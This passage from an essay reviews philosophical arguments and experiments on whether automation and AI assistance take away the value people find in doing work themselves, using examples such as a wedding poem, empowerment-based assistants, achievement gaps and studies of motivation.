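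A company that left these decisions to such models might therefore let its staff keep enjoyable work mainly when the work didn't matter much. That would suit someone who simply likes the activity, but not someone like the woman who carried water to her village, who valued the work because people needed it.

The experiments told people and models about enjoyment outright, on the screen or in the prompt, so they show how each weighs it but not whether either can detect it. Enjoyment is also only a rough stand-in for valuing a pursuit.

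An assistant helping someone with his own project is also in a different position from a manager. In these experiments, the organisation gets the accuracy and the employee gets the enjoyment, so the manager has to weigh one party's interest against the other's. But if a man asks an assistant for help with a poem for his sister's wedding, he decides how much the finished poem and the writing of it each matter, so the assistant should use his trade-off between the two rather than the average manager's. High stakes don't necessarily mean the better writer should do the work, either. He may not care who writes the verse in an office birthday card, but care a lot about writing the wedding poem himself.

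### What assistants are supposed to notice

Developers have begun to write rules that bear on such requests. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and revised it on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

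Human agency is one of the five values in the new version. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting it means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The revision adds default behaviours for this, along with guidance on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone intends and prefers.

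This gives an assistant a reason to consider whether the man wants to write the poem himself. But being able to do something is different from wanting to do it. A professional poet with a deadline may be glad to hand over a birthday card verse, while someone who has never written a line may want to struggle through a poem alone. An assistant that always tried to build people's abilities would annoy the poet, and one that did the work only for people who lacked the ability would let down the beginner.

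OpenAI also says its approach is founded on helping people "pursue what matters to them". That gives the assistant little guidance on the wedding poem until it knows whether the man cares more about having the poem or writing it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already favour, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The poem is a difficult case because the quickest way to satisfy the request may take away what the man wanted from it.

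Published rules are also only evidence of what a company wants, and don't show whether its models notice when a user values doing the work. Data on real conversations suggest that users often give the models little help with this. For *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic took 700,000 conversations with its Claude models from one week in February 2025, kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement, and used a language model to list the values that users stated. In 54.9% of these conversations, users stated none.

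The models were much weaker than current ones, but this figure describes the users. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues counted only the beliefs and preferences that users stated directly and ignored anything their choices implied, so the conversations may have contained clues that the figure leaves out. For example, a man who mentions that he has rewritten the second verse six times gives a fairly good hint about what he values without stating it.

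Stated values can be ambiguous too. Users stated authenticity most often, in 3.8% of the conversations. A man who wants an authentic wedding poem may want to write every word himself, or may just want it to sound like him. The researchers also found that Claude was especially likely to bring up human agency in discussions of the ethics of technology, where it was already relevant. Raising it there is easier than recognising that someone asking for a poem would rather write it themselves.

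Researchers could test detection directly by asking people in private whether they would accept a finished poem, and whether they would still write one even if it would never be any good. A model would then see only their requests and predict their answers. Collins and colleagues could adapt their experiment by replacing the enjoyment score with a few messages from the employee. They say it is unclear whether language models would estimate people's enjoyment as people do. In the study of AI and enjoyable work, GPT-4o, an older model, often misjudged how workers felt about their tasks, which is a discouraging sign.

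### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant could avoid the guess altogether by trying to keep many possibilities within a person's reach. Researchers call this aim *empowerment*. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it by how much a person's present action affects what happens later. If *s* is the present situation, *a* is the person's action and *s⁺* is a later situation, the measure is the average of

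log [ P(*s⁺* given *s* and *a*) / P(*s⁺* given *s*) ]

The fraction compares how likely the later situation is when we know her action with how likely it is when we don't. If her action makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Suppose a walker reaches a junction where two paths lead to different huts, and she is equally likely to take either. Knowing which path she took doubles the probability that she ends up at its hut, from ½ to 1, so the measure is 1 (using base-2 logarithms). If an assistant clears two blocked paths to two more huts, and she is then equally likely to take any of the four, the measure rises to 2. If it carries her to the summit whichever way she turns, the measure falls to 0. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore clear paths but not carry her, and it wouldn't need to know which hut she prefers.

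Myers and colleagues train their assistant to maximise the total of this measure over time, with later steps counting for less. They also prove that high empowerment over a long enough period guarantees at least a certain average reward, if people's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations and a person can eventually reach any of them. The average is over all those goals, so the guarantee doesn't protect somebody whose goal is unusual.

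They tested the method in the cooking game *Overcooked* and in a simple grid where the assistant moved blocks while a simulated person headed for a target. In a cramped *Overcooked* kitchen, their assistant helped its partner score 91 on average. An assistant that inferred the partner's rewards scored 39, lower than the 69 scored by one that acted at random. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the empowering assistant learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a different pot was nearly full.

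That looks considerate, and the scores show that acting on a bad inference can be worse than not trying to infer anything. But the partners were also computer programs, which could not mind having their work done for them.

The method has trouble with people who value a struggle. In the grid, the assistant helps by moving obstacles, but someone doing a maze for fun wants the walls to stay where they are. Clearing them gives her more control over where she ends up but takes away some of the challenge she wanted.

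Myers and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some goals reduce a person's options. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage families from having children for that reason. Similarly, a climber might leave her cable-car pass at home, and an assistant that brought it along would restore an option she had chosen to give up. An easy alternative can also change how much someone values a hard one, as it may have for the charity runners.

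Their measure also depends on what the person does now. An action she never takes adds nothing to it, so an assistant could let a path she doesn't use become overgrown without lowering her measured empowerment. This matters for learning, because a beginner may not yet do the things she hopes to learn to do.

### Alerts that leave out part of the answer

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant left some of the work to people. The 114 participants watched a screen of 24 changing numbers from four delivery drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds. Beforehand, participants read a briefing that covered either most of the coming problems or only a few.

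A spoken assistant helped the participants. Half had a standard version, which named problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other half had a version that took account of the briefing. If someone already expected trouble with the third drone's battery, it might just say "battery low", leave her to work out which drone it meant, and use the time saved to mention something else.

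After a shortened alert, participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time, although the words alone would have been enough for a right answer only 29% of the time. People with this assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the others. They rated it helpful after 92.9% of scenes, against 83.8%, and didn't find the task more demanding.

Das and colleagues point out that the two assistants also chose different problems to mention and mentioned them at different times, so not all of this can be credited to the work left to people. The adaptive assistant warned people about 94.1% of the problems missing from their briefings, compared with 38.3% for the standard one. People may have preferred an assistant that told them more of what they didn't know.

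The extra work also did not clearly help participants remember. When asked after each scene which numbers had become critical, the two groups did about equally well overall. To tell whether it is helping someone learn, an assistant would need better evidence than quick, accurate clicks.

The participants' comments are more relevant to what people value. One enjoyed supplying part of the answer because "it helps me feel like I have accomplished something on my own". Another complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". Both did the same task with the same assistant, which left them some of the work in order to save time. It could not tell that one of them liked this and the other didn't.

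The assistant in the study knew what each participant had read because the researchers had written the briefings. Das and colleagues note that an ordinary assistant would have to infer what a person knows and would sometimes be wrong. It would also have to infer what she wants to do herself, and the two inferences can support opposite decisions. For example, the participant who complained could probably have worked out the missing drone.

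### Three ways to help with a poem

The man going to a wedding has asked only for help with a poem. An assistant could ask what sort of help he wants, infer it from what he has said, or begin in a way that leaves the choice open. Some invented numbers help compare these policies.

Suppose he is equally likely to be one of two kinds of person. The first just wants a poem, which is worth 10 to him whoever writes it. The second gets 10 from writing it himself and nothing from a poem the assistant wrote. For both, the effort of writing subtracts 6 and answering a question subtracts 1.

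| What the assistant does | He wants the poem | He wants to write it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the poem | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Helps him write it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks, then does what he says | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Asking is better here than always doing one or the other. If the assistant instead infers which man he is, and is right with probability *q*, the average is 2 + 5*q*. That exceeds the average of 6 from asking only if the assistant is right more than 80% of the time. It might be that confident after a message like "write me something for Saturday" or one about six drafts of the second verse, but not after a bare request for help.

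People's answers can also be wrong. Someone may say he wants to write a poem himself because that sounds more loving, or ask for a finished one and later regret it. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking averages 5.5, and an inference needs to be right only 70% of the time to match that.

Asking is also a nuisance when nearly everyone wants the same thing. If only one in ten people wanted to do the writing, an assistant that always wrote the poem would average 9, compared with 8.4 for one that always asked. Routine emails are probably like this, since people in the survey on ownership seldom seemed to miss writing them. People probably differ more over whether they want to write a poem for a sister's wedding, and the assistant has to ask only once.

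The assistant might leave the choice open by asking what his sister was like as a child, suggesting he use one of those memories in the first verse, and mentioning that it can write the whole poem if he prefers. If he only wants a poem, he can say so in about the time it would take to answer a direct question, so he still gets 9. If he wants to write it, he has something to start from and hasn't been interrupted, so he gets 4 instead of 3. That advantage disappears if the offer of a finished poem makes his own effort seem pointless enough to lower that 4 by 1 or more.

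All this treats writing a poem as a single job. If he chooses to write it himself, he may want to find every word, or he may want a good poem that is recognisably his and be grateful for a better rhyme. The assistant will learn more about which he wants when he gets stuck. It makes sense to offer a hint before a finished line, because he can still ask for the line after a hint, but once he has read the line he can no longer find it himself.

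## Arguments over whether automation destroys value

The man going to a wedding could at least decide how much of the poem to write, but a machine might instead supply the result of everything he would ever have done. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes such a device in one sentence. This *result machine* "produces in the world any result you would produce" and also makes its user's contribution to anything people do together.

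Nozick's result machine comes at the end of a series of thought experiments. Refusing the first, the experience machine, shows that someone cares about something besides experience, but not what. They might refuse only because they want a great novel to exist, and not just the feeling of writing one. Nozick then adds a transformation machine, which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. They may also want to make a difference in the world, which the result machine is meant to cover. With it, the novel exists and people read it, but its supposed author never wrote a word. The experience machine supplies neither the outcome nor the pursuit, whereas the result machine supplies every outcome without any pursuit, which extends the cable car example to a whole life.

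Nozick thinks the most disturbing thing about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that people may want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality. He relies on the reader's reaction to handing over a whole life, which is a poor guide to handing over part of one. Someone who is horrified by the result machine might happily use it for the laundry. Only a person who was like the sightseer in everything they did could use it for everything without losing anything.

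The result machine also produces only what its user would have produced, so nobody else gets a better novel out of it. Real machines often do a job better or more cheaply than people do, so refusing to use them, unlike refusing the result machine, can leave other people worse off.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that when machines take over paid work, a job or a task at a time, they open *achievement gaps*, in which workers lose chances to achieve things. Adapting Bradford's account, they assess an achievement by four variables: how valuable the output is, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort, time or stress their commitment took, and how voluntary it was.

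They weigh these together, and none is a strict requirement. Someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something. An output needn't be valuable, as long as it isn't bad. They regard the Go champion Lee Sedol's 18 world titles as neither good nor bad for the world, but as signs of an excellence that deserves praise. Effort or sacrifice counts only if it isn't arbitrary, and finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement.

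When a machine replaces a worker completely, she can no longer achieve anything in that job. Danaher and Nyholm focus more on people who keep their jobs but share the work with machines. In a car factory, engineers might design a car for robots to build, mechanics might maintain the robots, or workers might assemble a car that an algorithm designed. Danaher and Nyholm argue that such arrangements tend to weaken three of the four variables.

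Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation makes people's role in the work peripheral, which lowers the value of their own output. They compare maintenance workers to a band's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm doesn't need foresight or creativity. The cost of commitment also falls, because the machines are largely meant to save effort. Uber's software, for example, finds a driver's passengers and plans the journey. Once robots build a car, the workers can no longer say that they built it. Danaher and Nyholm think automation may also narrow people's choice of work, but they give this little weight because something done involuntarily can still be an achievement.

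An Uber driver might object that his job is still demanding, because he drives longer hours and has to worry about his ratings. One reply is that the longer hours may only reflect low pay, and that putting more effort into producing something less valuable is still a loss.

The argument is convincing about people who take orders from software, but less so about the others. A mechanic who keeps a line of robots running contributes to many more cars than an assembler did, and finding a fault may be harder than fitting the same door all day. Danaher and Nyholm also say that the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee, were not responsible for its winning moves, because it learned them by itself. That is true, but the designers were trying to build a program that could win, and they succeeded at that difficult task. So whether automation opens an achievement gap depends on which output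 we count as the worker's own.

### Some losses or fewer chances overall

The term "achievement gap" echoes "responsibility gap", a case where a machine does harm and somebody ought to be to blame, but nobody fits. Danaher and Nyholm present the achievement gap as the positive counterpart. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) reports an objection from the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who denies that the two problems have the same structure. For example, people will look for someone to blame after an accident in a fully automated factory, but after a good day's production they have no reason to think that anyone has earned praise, so there is no matching gap in praise. But Tigard agrees that automation may deprive people of chances to achieve something, which is the loss at issue here.

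Scripter's own criticism is that the argument conflates two claims. The weak claim is that automation will remove some chances to achieve things at work, and the strong claim is that it will leave fewer chances overall. To establish the strong claim, Danaher and Nyholm would have to show that automation removes more jobs and tasks in which people can achieve something than it creates. This is an empirical question, closely related to economists' long-running debate over whether new technology mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them. Scripter thinks automation can also increase people's chances to achieve things, through what he calls achievement spread and achievement swaps. He adds that people whose work is directed by an algorithm have mainly lost autonomy, and he finds delivery driving an odd example of a threatened achievement.

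He sets the weak claim aside because gains elsewhere might easily offset the losses. This reasoning suits a government concerned with total achievement, but it is less helpful to the people who lose out. AI finally let the two survey respondents who couldn't draw see the picture books they had imagined. If publishers stop hiring an illustrator because AI can make the pictures, she has less achievement, even though there may be more in the world overall.

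The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas also thinks automation threatens achievement. Big Think's *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* reports that he wants people to consider the likely loss of opportunities for "striving and succeeding". The article describes achievement as using human powers to meet difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end", and warns that workers may come to feel their jobs are pointless. The worthwhile end matters to Tasioulas, who denied that Joe's year of counting grass was a valuable achievement. Automation can make a job seem not worth doing even when the job remains just as difficult.

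### Doing by hand what a machine does better

The usual reply is that a machine that bakes bread doesn't stop anyone from baking. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, point out that a mountaineer still gets satisfaction from a climb even if a helicopter could take her to the top. How well this reply works for other people depends on what the machine changes. The activity may no longer be available, it may be available but no longer needed, or it may be available and never have depended on anyone's need, like the mountaineer's climb.

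Chess is in the same position as the climb. Nobody ever needed a game of chess to be won, and people can still play each other by the same rules when a program plays better than any human. Someone who plays for the struggle can therefore carry on, though a professional may lose income, prestige or the sense of being at the top. When Lee gave up Go, he said he had lost that sense.

A baker's position is more complicated. When a factory starts to supply good cheap bread, she can still bake at home. But if she used to get up at three because the village had no other bread, she has lost her reason to do so, like the woman who carried water. She may also have loved running a bakery, with regular customers and an apprentice. That requires other people's cooperation, so she can't continue if they all buy factory bread.

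Doctors depend on other people even more. Once a machine diagnoses better than doctors do, few patients will want a doctor's unaided opinion, and a good doctor won't want to press it on them. So when her work is no longer needed, she may soon be unable to do it. She could diagnose old scans at home, which would exercise the same skill but wouldn't help anyone.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. The climbers' formula couldn't represent the water carrier because it gave pursuit a fixed value. The revised formula counts part of that value only while somebody needs the work, and it leaves out any extra value in succeeding by one's own efforts. The outcome keeps its value throughout because the machine supplies the bread and the cures.

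| Person | Outcome | Doing the work | Being needed | Before the machine | Available but not needed | No longer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Doctor | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Chess player | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The chess player loses nothing when a machine can do what she does, but she would lose everything she values about chess if she could no longer play. If the doctor and the baker both had to stop work, the doctor would lose less, because she mostly valued her patients' recovery. If the machine cures enough extra patients to raise the value of that outcome from 6 to 10, the doctor is no worse off by her own standards, even if she never practises again.

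Scripter also describes an argument by Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther that full automation would take away the point of trying. They call this a *striving gap*. If machines already produce everything valuable, they argue, a worker can't rationally intend to bring about valuable results through her job. This goes too far if it applies to everyone who works by hand when a machine could do the job. A woman who bakes a loaf can rationally intend to produce it, because it is just as good to eat whether or not a factory could have made it. But she can't rationally intend to save somebody from going without bread. Automation therefore takes away a reason to try from people who care about making that sort of difference, but not from people who care about making bread.

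*All Play and No Work?* (2025) raises the more practical problem that AI could weaken people's incentives to do research or make art, and so lead to a "great deskilling of humanity". Someone can bake or paint alone, but few people reach a high standard without teachers, colleagues and years of paid practice. An activity could therefore remain open to today's experts but be much less accessible to their grandchildren. The paper also argues that the existence of capable AI would undermine the value of such work even for those who keep doing it. That seems likely for research towards a cure that a machine could find sooner, but it is harder to accept for a painter who wants to show how her own street looks to her.

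### A carpenter and a scientist in Utopia

Suits ends *The Grasshopper* with a world in which nobody needs anything. Machines respond to people's thoughts and supply whatever they want, and every scientific question has an answer on file. Two inhabitants grow restless. One takes up carpentry and builds houses, although he could have any house by wishing for it. The other investigates scientific problems without looking up the answers.

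Suits argues that both men are playing games. The carpenter aims at a finished house but gives up the most efficient way of getting it so that he can do the building, which fits Suits's definition of a game. A carpenter in our world might make the same movements with the same tools and not be playing, because he needs to make them to get a house built. So automation can turn work into a game without changing anything the worker does. This would greatly bother someone who built houses because people were homeless, but not a striver.

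Suits thinks a life of games is the ideal, but at the end of his story the Grasshopper imagines the inhabitants of this utopia deciding that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that old scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines.

The scientist is less clearly playing than the carpenter. Even with the answer on file, a person who wants to understand why the planets move as they do still has to do some thinking, though much less if she reads a good explanation. But if she wants to be the first to discover something, she can't do that in Suits's Utopia. Lederman (2026) makes this point in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* with the race to the South Pole. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated because he could no longer be first. If machines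 made all the discoveries, nobody could live a life like Amundsen's.

Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas, used to dread this but has come to think that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life. The value lies in the joy of discovery, the understanding it brings, or the problem it solves. The example is good evidence about being first, but it doesn't settle whether being needed matters. The alien never shared the drug, so people still needed Fleming to find it. If every chemist had already sold penicillin, his discovery would have saved nobody, and his life would seem to have lost something important.

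### Danaher and Bostrom on life without work

John Danaher, who later wrote about achievement gaps with Nyholm, welcomes a world like Suits's. *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016) sets aside how society should share out the money and argues that people can find excellence, community, status and a chance to contribute in hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more often if they didn't have to earn a living. In his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), which Lederman quotes, Danaher says that "work is bad for most people most of the time" and that we should hasten the day when it can be done without us. He accepts that machines may cut people off from much of science and from solving moral problems such as poverty, but thinks people could still flourish by playing games, among which he includes crafts, sports and virtual worlds.

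This is consistent with his worry about achievement gaps. On the account he shares with Nyholm, a neutral result can still be an achievement, so a world of games would contain plenty of achievements, though they would be less valuable than a cure for malaria, other things being equal.

Danaher's picture of work also fits a lot of people. Lederman describes Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. He gave up, cycled to Tibet and back, and in 2021 wrote a post in praise of "lying flat", an idea that overworked young people across China took up. Cordasco and Véliz cite a 2017 Gallup poll in which about 85% of people did not feel engaged with their jobs. Some of them may still be content with their jobs, but the figure suggests that for many workers the value of the pursuit is small, or even negative, and that they would gain from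 automation if they kept their income.

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues that pointing to other sources of meaning overlooks what happens to people whose lives are already established. What someone finds meaningful depends on her history, including the skills she has built and the people who know her for them. A radiologist who loses her profession at 55 can join a chess club, but the club won't replace thirty years of medicine. Scripter is writing about a transitional period in which many people have lost their work and many others still have theirs.

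This also limits a comparison that Lederman attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting, yet people today don't find their lives meaningless without it. The comparison gives some reason to expect that later generations will find their lives meaningful, but it doesn't show that the last hunters lost nothing.

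In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further than Danaher and asks what people would have left to do if technology could also replace their leisure activities. A pill might keep them fit, and a direct change to the brain might teach them a language. The man who climbs for exercise would then have no reason to climb. Even so, Bostrom thinks several kinds of purpose would survive. People could set themselves goals they can reach only by their own efforts, as players do in games. They could also find purposes in their ties to others, such as keeping a promise, honouring the dead or carrying on a tradition.

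The wedding poem shows why purposes of this second sort survive. If the sister wants a poem from her brother, a machine can't give her one, however well it writes. He is needed, and nobody has to go hungry or fall ill for him to be needed. In Sen's terms, she wants a comprehensive outcome, which includes who wrote the poem. Bostrom's point offers the water carrier something that a life of games doesn't, because she wanted to be useful to others. But it may not offer her enough, because villagers who are happy to let her carry water for old times' sake don't depend on her as they did before the pipeline.

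### Patients, customers and protected jobs

One could try to preserve people's work by keeping machines away from it. *All Play and No Work?* concludes that the threat to meaning gives us a reason to slow down the development of AI, though other considerations might outweigh it. Cordasco and Véliz reject the idea. They consider two policies: halting AI altogether, or developing it but not using it where it would replace people. They think a halt is unfeasible, because neither countries nor companies have enough reason to stop, and too demanding, because people would give up advances that could relieve a great deal of suffering.

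They think that holding back existing machines would fail even the workers it was meant to protect. A janitor who takes pride in supporting his family would know that a machine could do his job and that the state could afford to pay him a basic income. He would be working as a favour to himself, which they think he might find humiliating. A radiologist might stay proud of her work by persuading herself that the machine is less accurate than it is. But they argue that pride based on a false belief is hardly worth having, for much the same reason that people refuse the experience machine. Suits's Utopians make the same mistake when they convince themselves that their houses are better than machine-built ones.

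The argument about humiliation rests on intuition, not evidence about how protected workers feel. Musicians in a subsidised orchestra know that they depend on public money, and many are surely proud of how they play. The janitor, however, cared mainly about providing for his family, and the policy makes that part of his work unnecessary. Protection can therefore work for people who value doing the work, but not for those who value being needed.

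Keeping automation out also harms people who wanted only the result. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day on 220 days a year, and a machine would find one more cancer in every thousand scans than she does. If the hospital keeps the machine out so that she can go on working alone, it misses 11 cancers a year that the machine would have found. Those patients didn't agree to go undiagnosed for the sake of her job satisfaction. She probably wouldn't want them to, and Cordasco and Véliz suggest that a radiologist who cared about reducing suffering might feel obliged to campaign for the machine that would replace her. As long as she and the machine together do better than the machine alone, the hospital still needs her and the conflict doesn't arise.

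Lederman believes that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and makes a life go better, so a world where nobody needs help would lack something valuable. But he thinks it is narcissistic to lament the end of disease and suffering because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". He is right that a doctor shouldn't want people to stay ill for her sake, but she can still be sorry that her work is over, much as parents can miss being needed by a small child without wishing the child had never grown up.

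The same reasoning gives a different answer where other people have less at stake. A chess tournament can ban computer help with almost no harm to anyone, since the spectators came to watch people play. Bread falls in between. A law against factory bread would make every family in the village pay more for bread to preserve the baker's way of life, including those who can least afford it. Without such a law, customers who like the idea of her kneading the dough can pay extra for it, and the others can buy the cheaper loaf. She may keep her bakery if enough customers pay extra, but there may not be enough of them.

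## Experiments on motivation when AI does part of the work

People who use AI at work often hand over only part of a task and then do the next one alone, rather than losing a whole occupation as the baker and the radiologist might. The results of experiments on how this affects motivation seem to conflict. In several, people who had written something with AI reported less motivation afterwards or found the work less meaningful. But in dozens of classroom studies, students who used AI became more motivated on average.

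### Going back to working alone

In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues published four online experiments in which more than 3,500 people did office tasks such as writing Facebook posts, drafting emails and reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some participants used ChatGPT for their first task but not their second, while others did both tasks alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

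Wu and colleagues report in *Research*, an article for managers from the American Association for Physician Leadership, that using AI made performance reviews longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and made emails warmer. But when people who had used AI then did a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked without AI throughout.

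The drop in motivation came after people stopped using the AI, so it doesn't show that the assisted task had lost its value to them. We would also expect roughly this drop from people who cared only about the result. Someone who climbs mountains only for the view will probably find the walk up more tedious if she took a cable car up another mountain the day before, while someone who values the climb itself might be glad to walk again.

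Wu and colleagues think AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the parts that make it stimulating. They also found that people felt less in control when they worked with AI and regained their sense of control once they worked alone. Under self-determination theory, motivation should have recovered too, but it fell, which suggests that the contrast between an easy task and a harder one matters more here than control does. The effect of this contrast may wear off, as the dip after a bonus did in Goswami's experiments, but a single unaided task isn't enough to tell.

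Elena Lee and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence of tasks but distinguished two ways of using AI. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, 269 people did writing tasks suited to their occupations. Some wrote alone, some copied what the AI produced, and some wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. Everyone then did another task alone.

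Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that people who copied from AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who wrote alone, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. Yet they rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher. On the next task, their satisfaction with the result fell to 21% below that of people who had never used AI. People who drafted first and then used AI were much like those who worked alone.

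Satisfaction may have fallen simply because people had just seen a better piece of writing than their own. The loss of meaning is harder to explain that way, and it persisted through the unaided task, though the whole experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks people who see AI do their job well come to feel that nobody needs them. If so, their loss was more like the water carrier's than a striver's, because they could still write as many emails as they liked.

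### Who has the ideas

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied which stages of writing a story people did themselves. The 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone and, on a different day, another with ChatGPT 3.5 under one of three randomly assigned arrangements.

| Arrangement | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing | Similarity between stories |
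|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | AI, with the student's approval | AI, with the student's approval | 0.779 |
| Planning | Student | AI, with the student's approval | 0.710 |
| Sharing | Both | Both | 0.743 |
| No AI (first day) | Student | Student | 0.647 |

The last column measures how close each story's content was to the average of the others in its group, where 1 would mean identical. The approvers' stories were the most alike. Each combined more genres than a typical story written without AI, but the AI steered different students towards the same combinations.

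Students reported taking 36.2% less time overall on the second day than on the first. They reported spending 68.6% less time on drafting but more on editing. Practice may explain some of the reduction, since everyone wrote alone first. The three arrangements took about the same time, including the one in which students did the planning themselves.

Planners and sharers also rated the process as more satisfying, more flexible and more effective than approvers did. The approvers' rating of flexibility fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much this rating changed. In essays afterwards, approvers expressed less pride in their stories, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

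The planners left most of the writing to the AI but expressed about as much pride as the sharers. Many of these students apparently cared more about deciding what happened in the story than about choosing the words.

But approvers also ended up with worse stories. Raters judged that the overall quality of their stories fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale relative to the sharers' stories, and the approvers' stories were less interesting than the ones they had written alone. A student who wanted only a good story would therefore have been disappointed too. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to persist as AI improves, because they think it reflects a wish to use one's own judgement and feel creative ownership. They could test this by repeating the experiment with a current model, which writes far better than ChatGPT 3.5 did. If approvers got excellent stories and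 were still dissatisfied, the quality of the stories could not be the reason.

### Students who became more motivated

In the classroom studies, by contrast, students who used AI were on average more motivated to learn than those who didn't. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 controlled studies with 6,059 participants in total and found an average difference of 0.764 standard deviations. If motivation follows a bell curve, the average AI user would be at about the 78th percentile of the comparison group.

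That effect is large, but it varies so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one classroom. Fang and colleagues attributed 93.7% of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The effect was larger at university than at school, and larger for languages than for other subjects.

Shao and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, studied 200 science and engineering students doing scientific writing, some with help from the AI model DeepSeek and others with conventional support. Those with DeepSeek reported more intrinsic motivation afterwards, and the difference was greater among students with weaker academic records. A weak student who can't get past her opening paragraph isn't having the sort of struggle that Nguyen's climbers enjoy, and help with that paragraph may let her do more of the writing.

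In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Those with AI enjoyed the learning more, spent more of their time reading and searching, and did better on a test taken without AI. A week later, the gains remained for students who had used the AI as a tutor but had faded for those who had let it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so the second group may have been less interested to begin with.

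Results from longer studies are mixed. Fang and colleagues cite one in which using AI for seven months helped students stay enthusiastic, and another in which students who learned English with ChatGPT for ten weeks were less motivated than their classmates. The excitement of a new tool may fade within weeks, so an experiment that lasts one afternoon could overstate the benefit. It could also overstate the harm if people get used to switching between AI and unaided work.

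### Task, role and measure

The conflict comes partly from differences between the tasks. An AI can write an office worker's whole email, but it can only help a student learn, unless she just wants to hand in the homework.

The creativity of a task seems to have a less consistent effect. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025), people reported more enjoyment with the AI assistant Copilot when they worked on a poem, but not when they reflected on their own memories. Both tasks are personal, but AI can write a decent poem for someone who wants one, while nobody else can recall her memories for her. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that AI could make creative tasks a worse experience.

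The person's role explains more. Lee's participants lost little when they drafted first, and Hosanagar and Ahn's students were happier when they had a say in the story. Students in the classroom studies often kept that sort of role. *Generative AI and student motivation* (Pan, Abuhassna and Jiang, 2026) reviews 39 studies, and the most common use of AI, in 17 of them, was to get feedback on one's own work. The review's list of 20 activities for classifying the studies does not include asking the AI to write the essay. Since 25 of the studies took place in China and 34 in higher education, it is unclear how far their results apply to schoolchildren or to employees elsewhere.

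Role can't explain everything, because Lee's copiers had the most passive role and still enjoyed themselves more. They also found the work less meaningful, so a researcher who asked only about enjoyment would have reached the opposite conclusion about AI from one who asked only about meaning. The timing of the question also matters. Shao and Wang asked about motivation after students had written with AI, while Wu's participants became less motivated when they had to do without it, so the same person could give both answers on the same day.

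### Illustrators who stopped sooner

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), "motivation" means willingness to keep improving a piece of work, which has little to do with feelings. The researchers had 219 professional and student illustrators draw two scenes from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each and prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for the best. For the second drawing, 168 of them could use an AI image generator. The researchers recorded the work and had experts rate each picture as it stood at 15-minute intervals.

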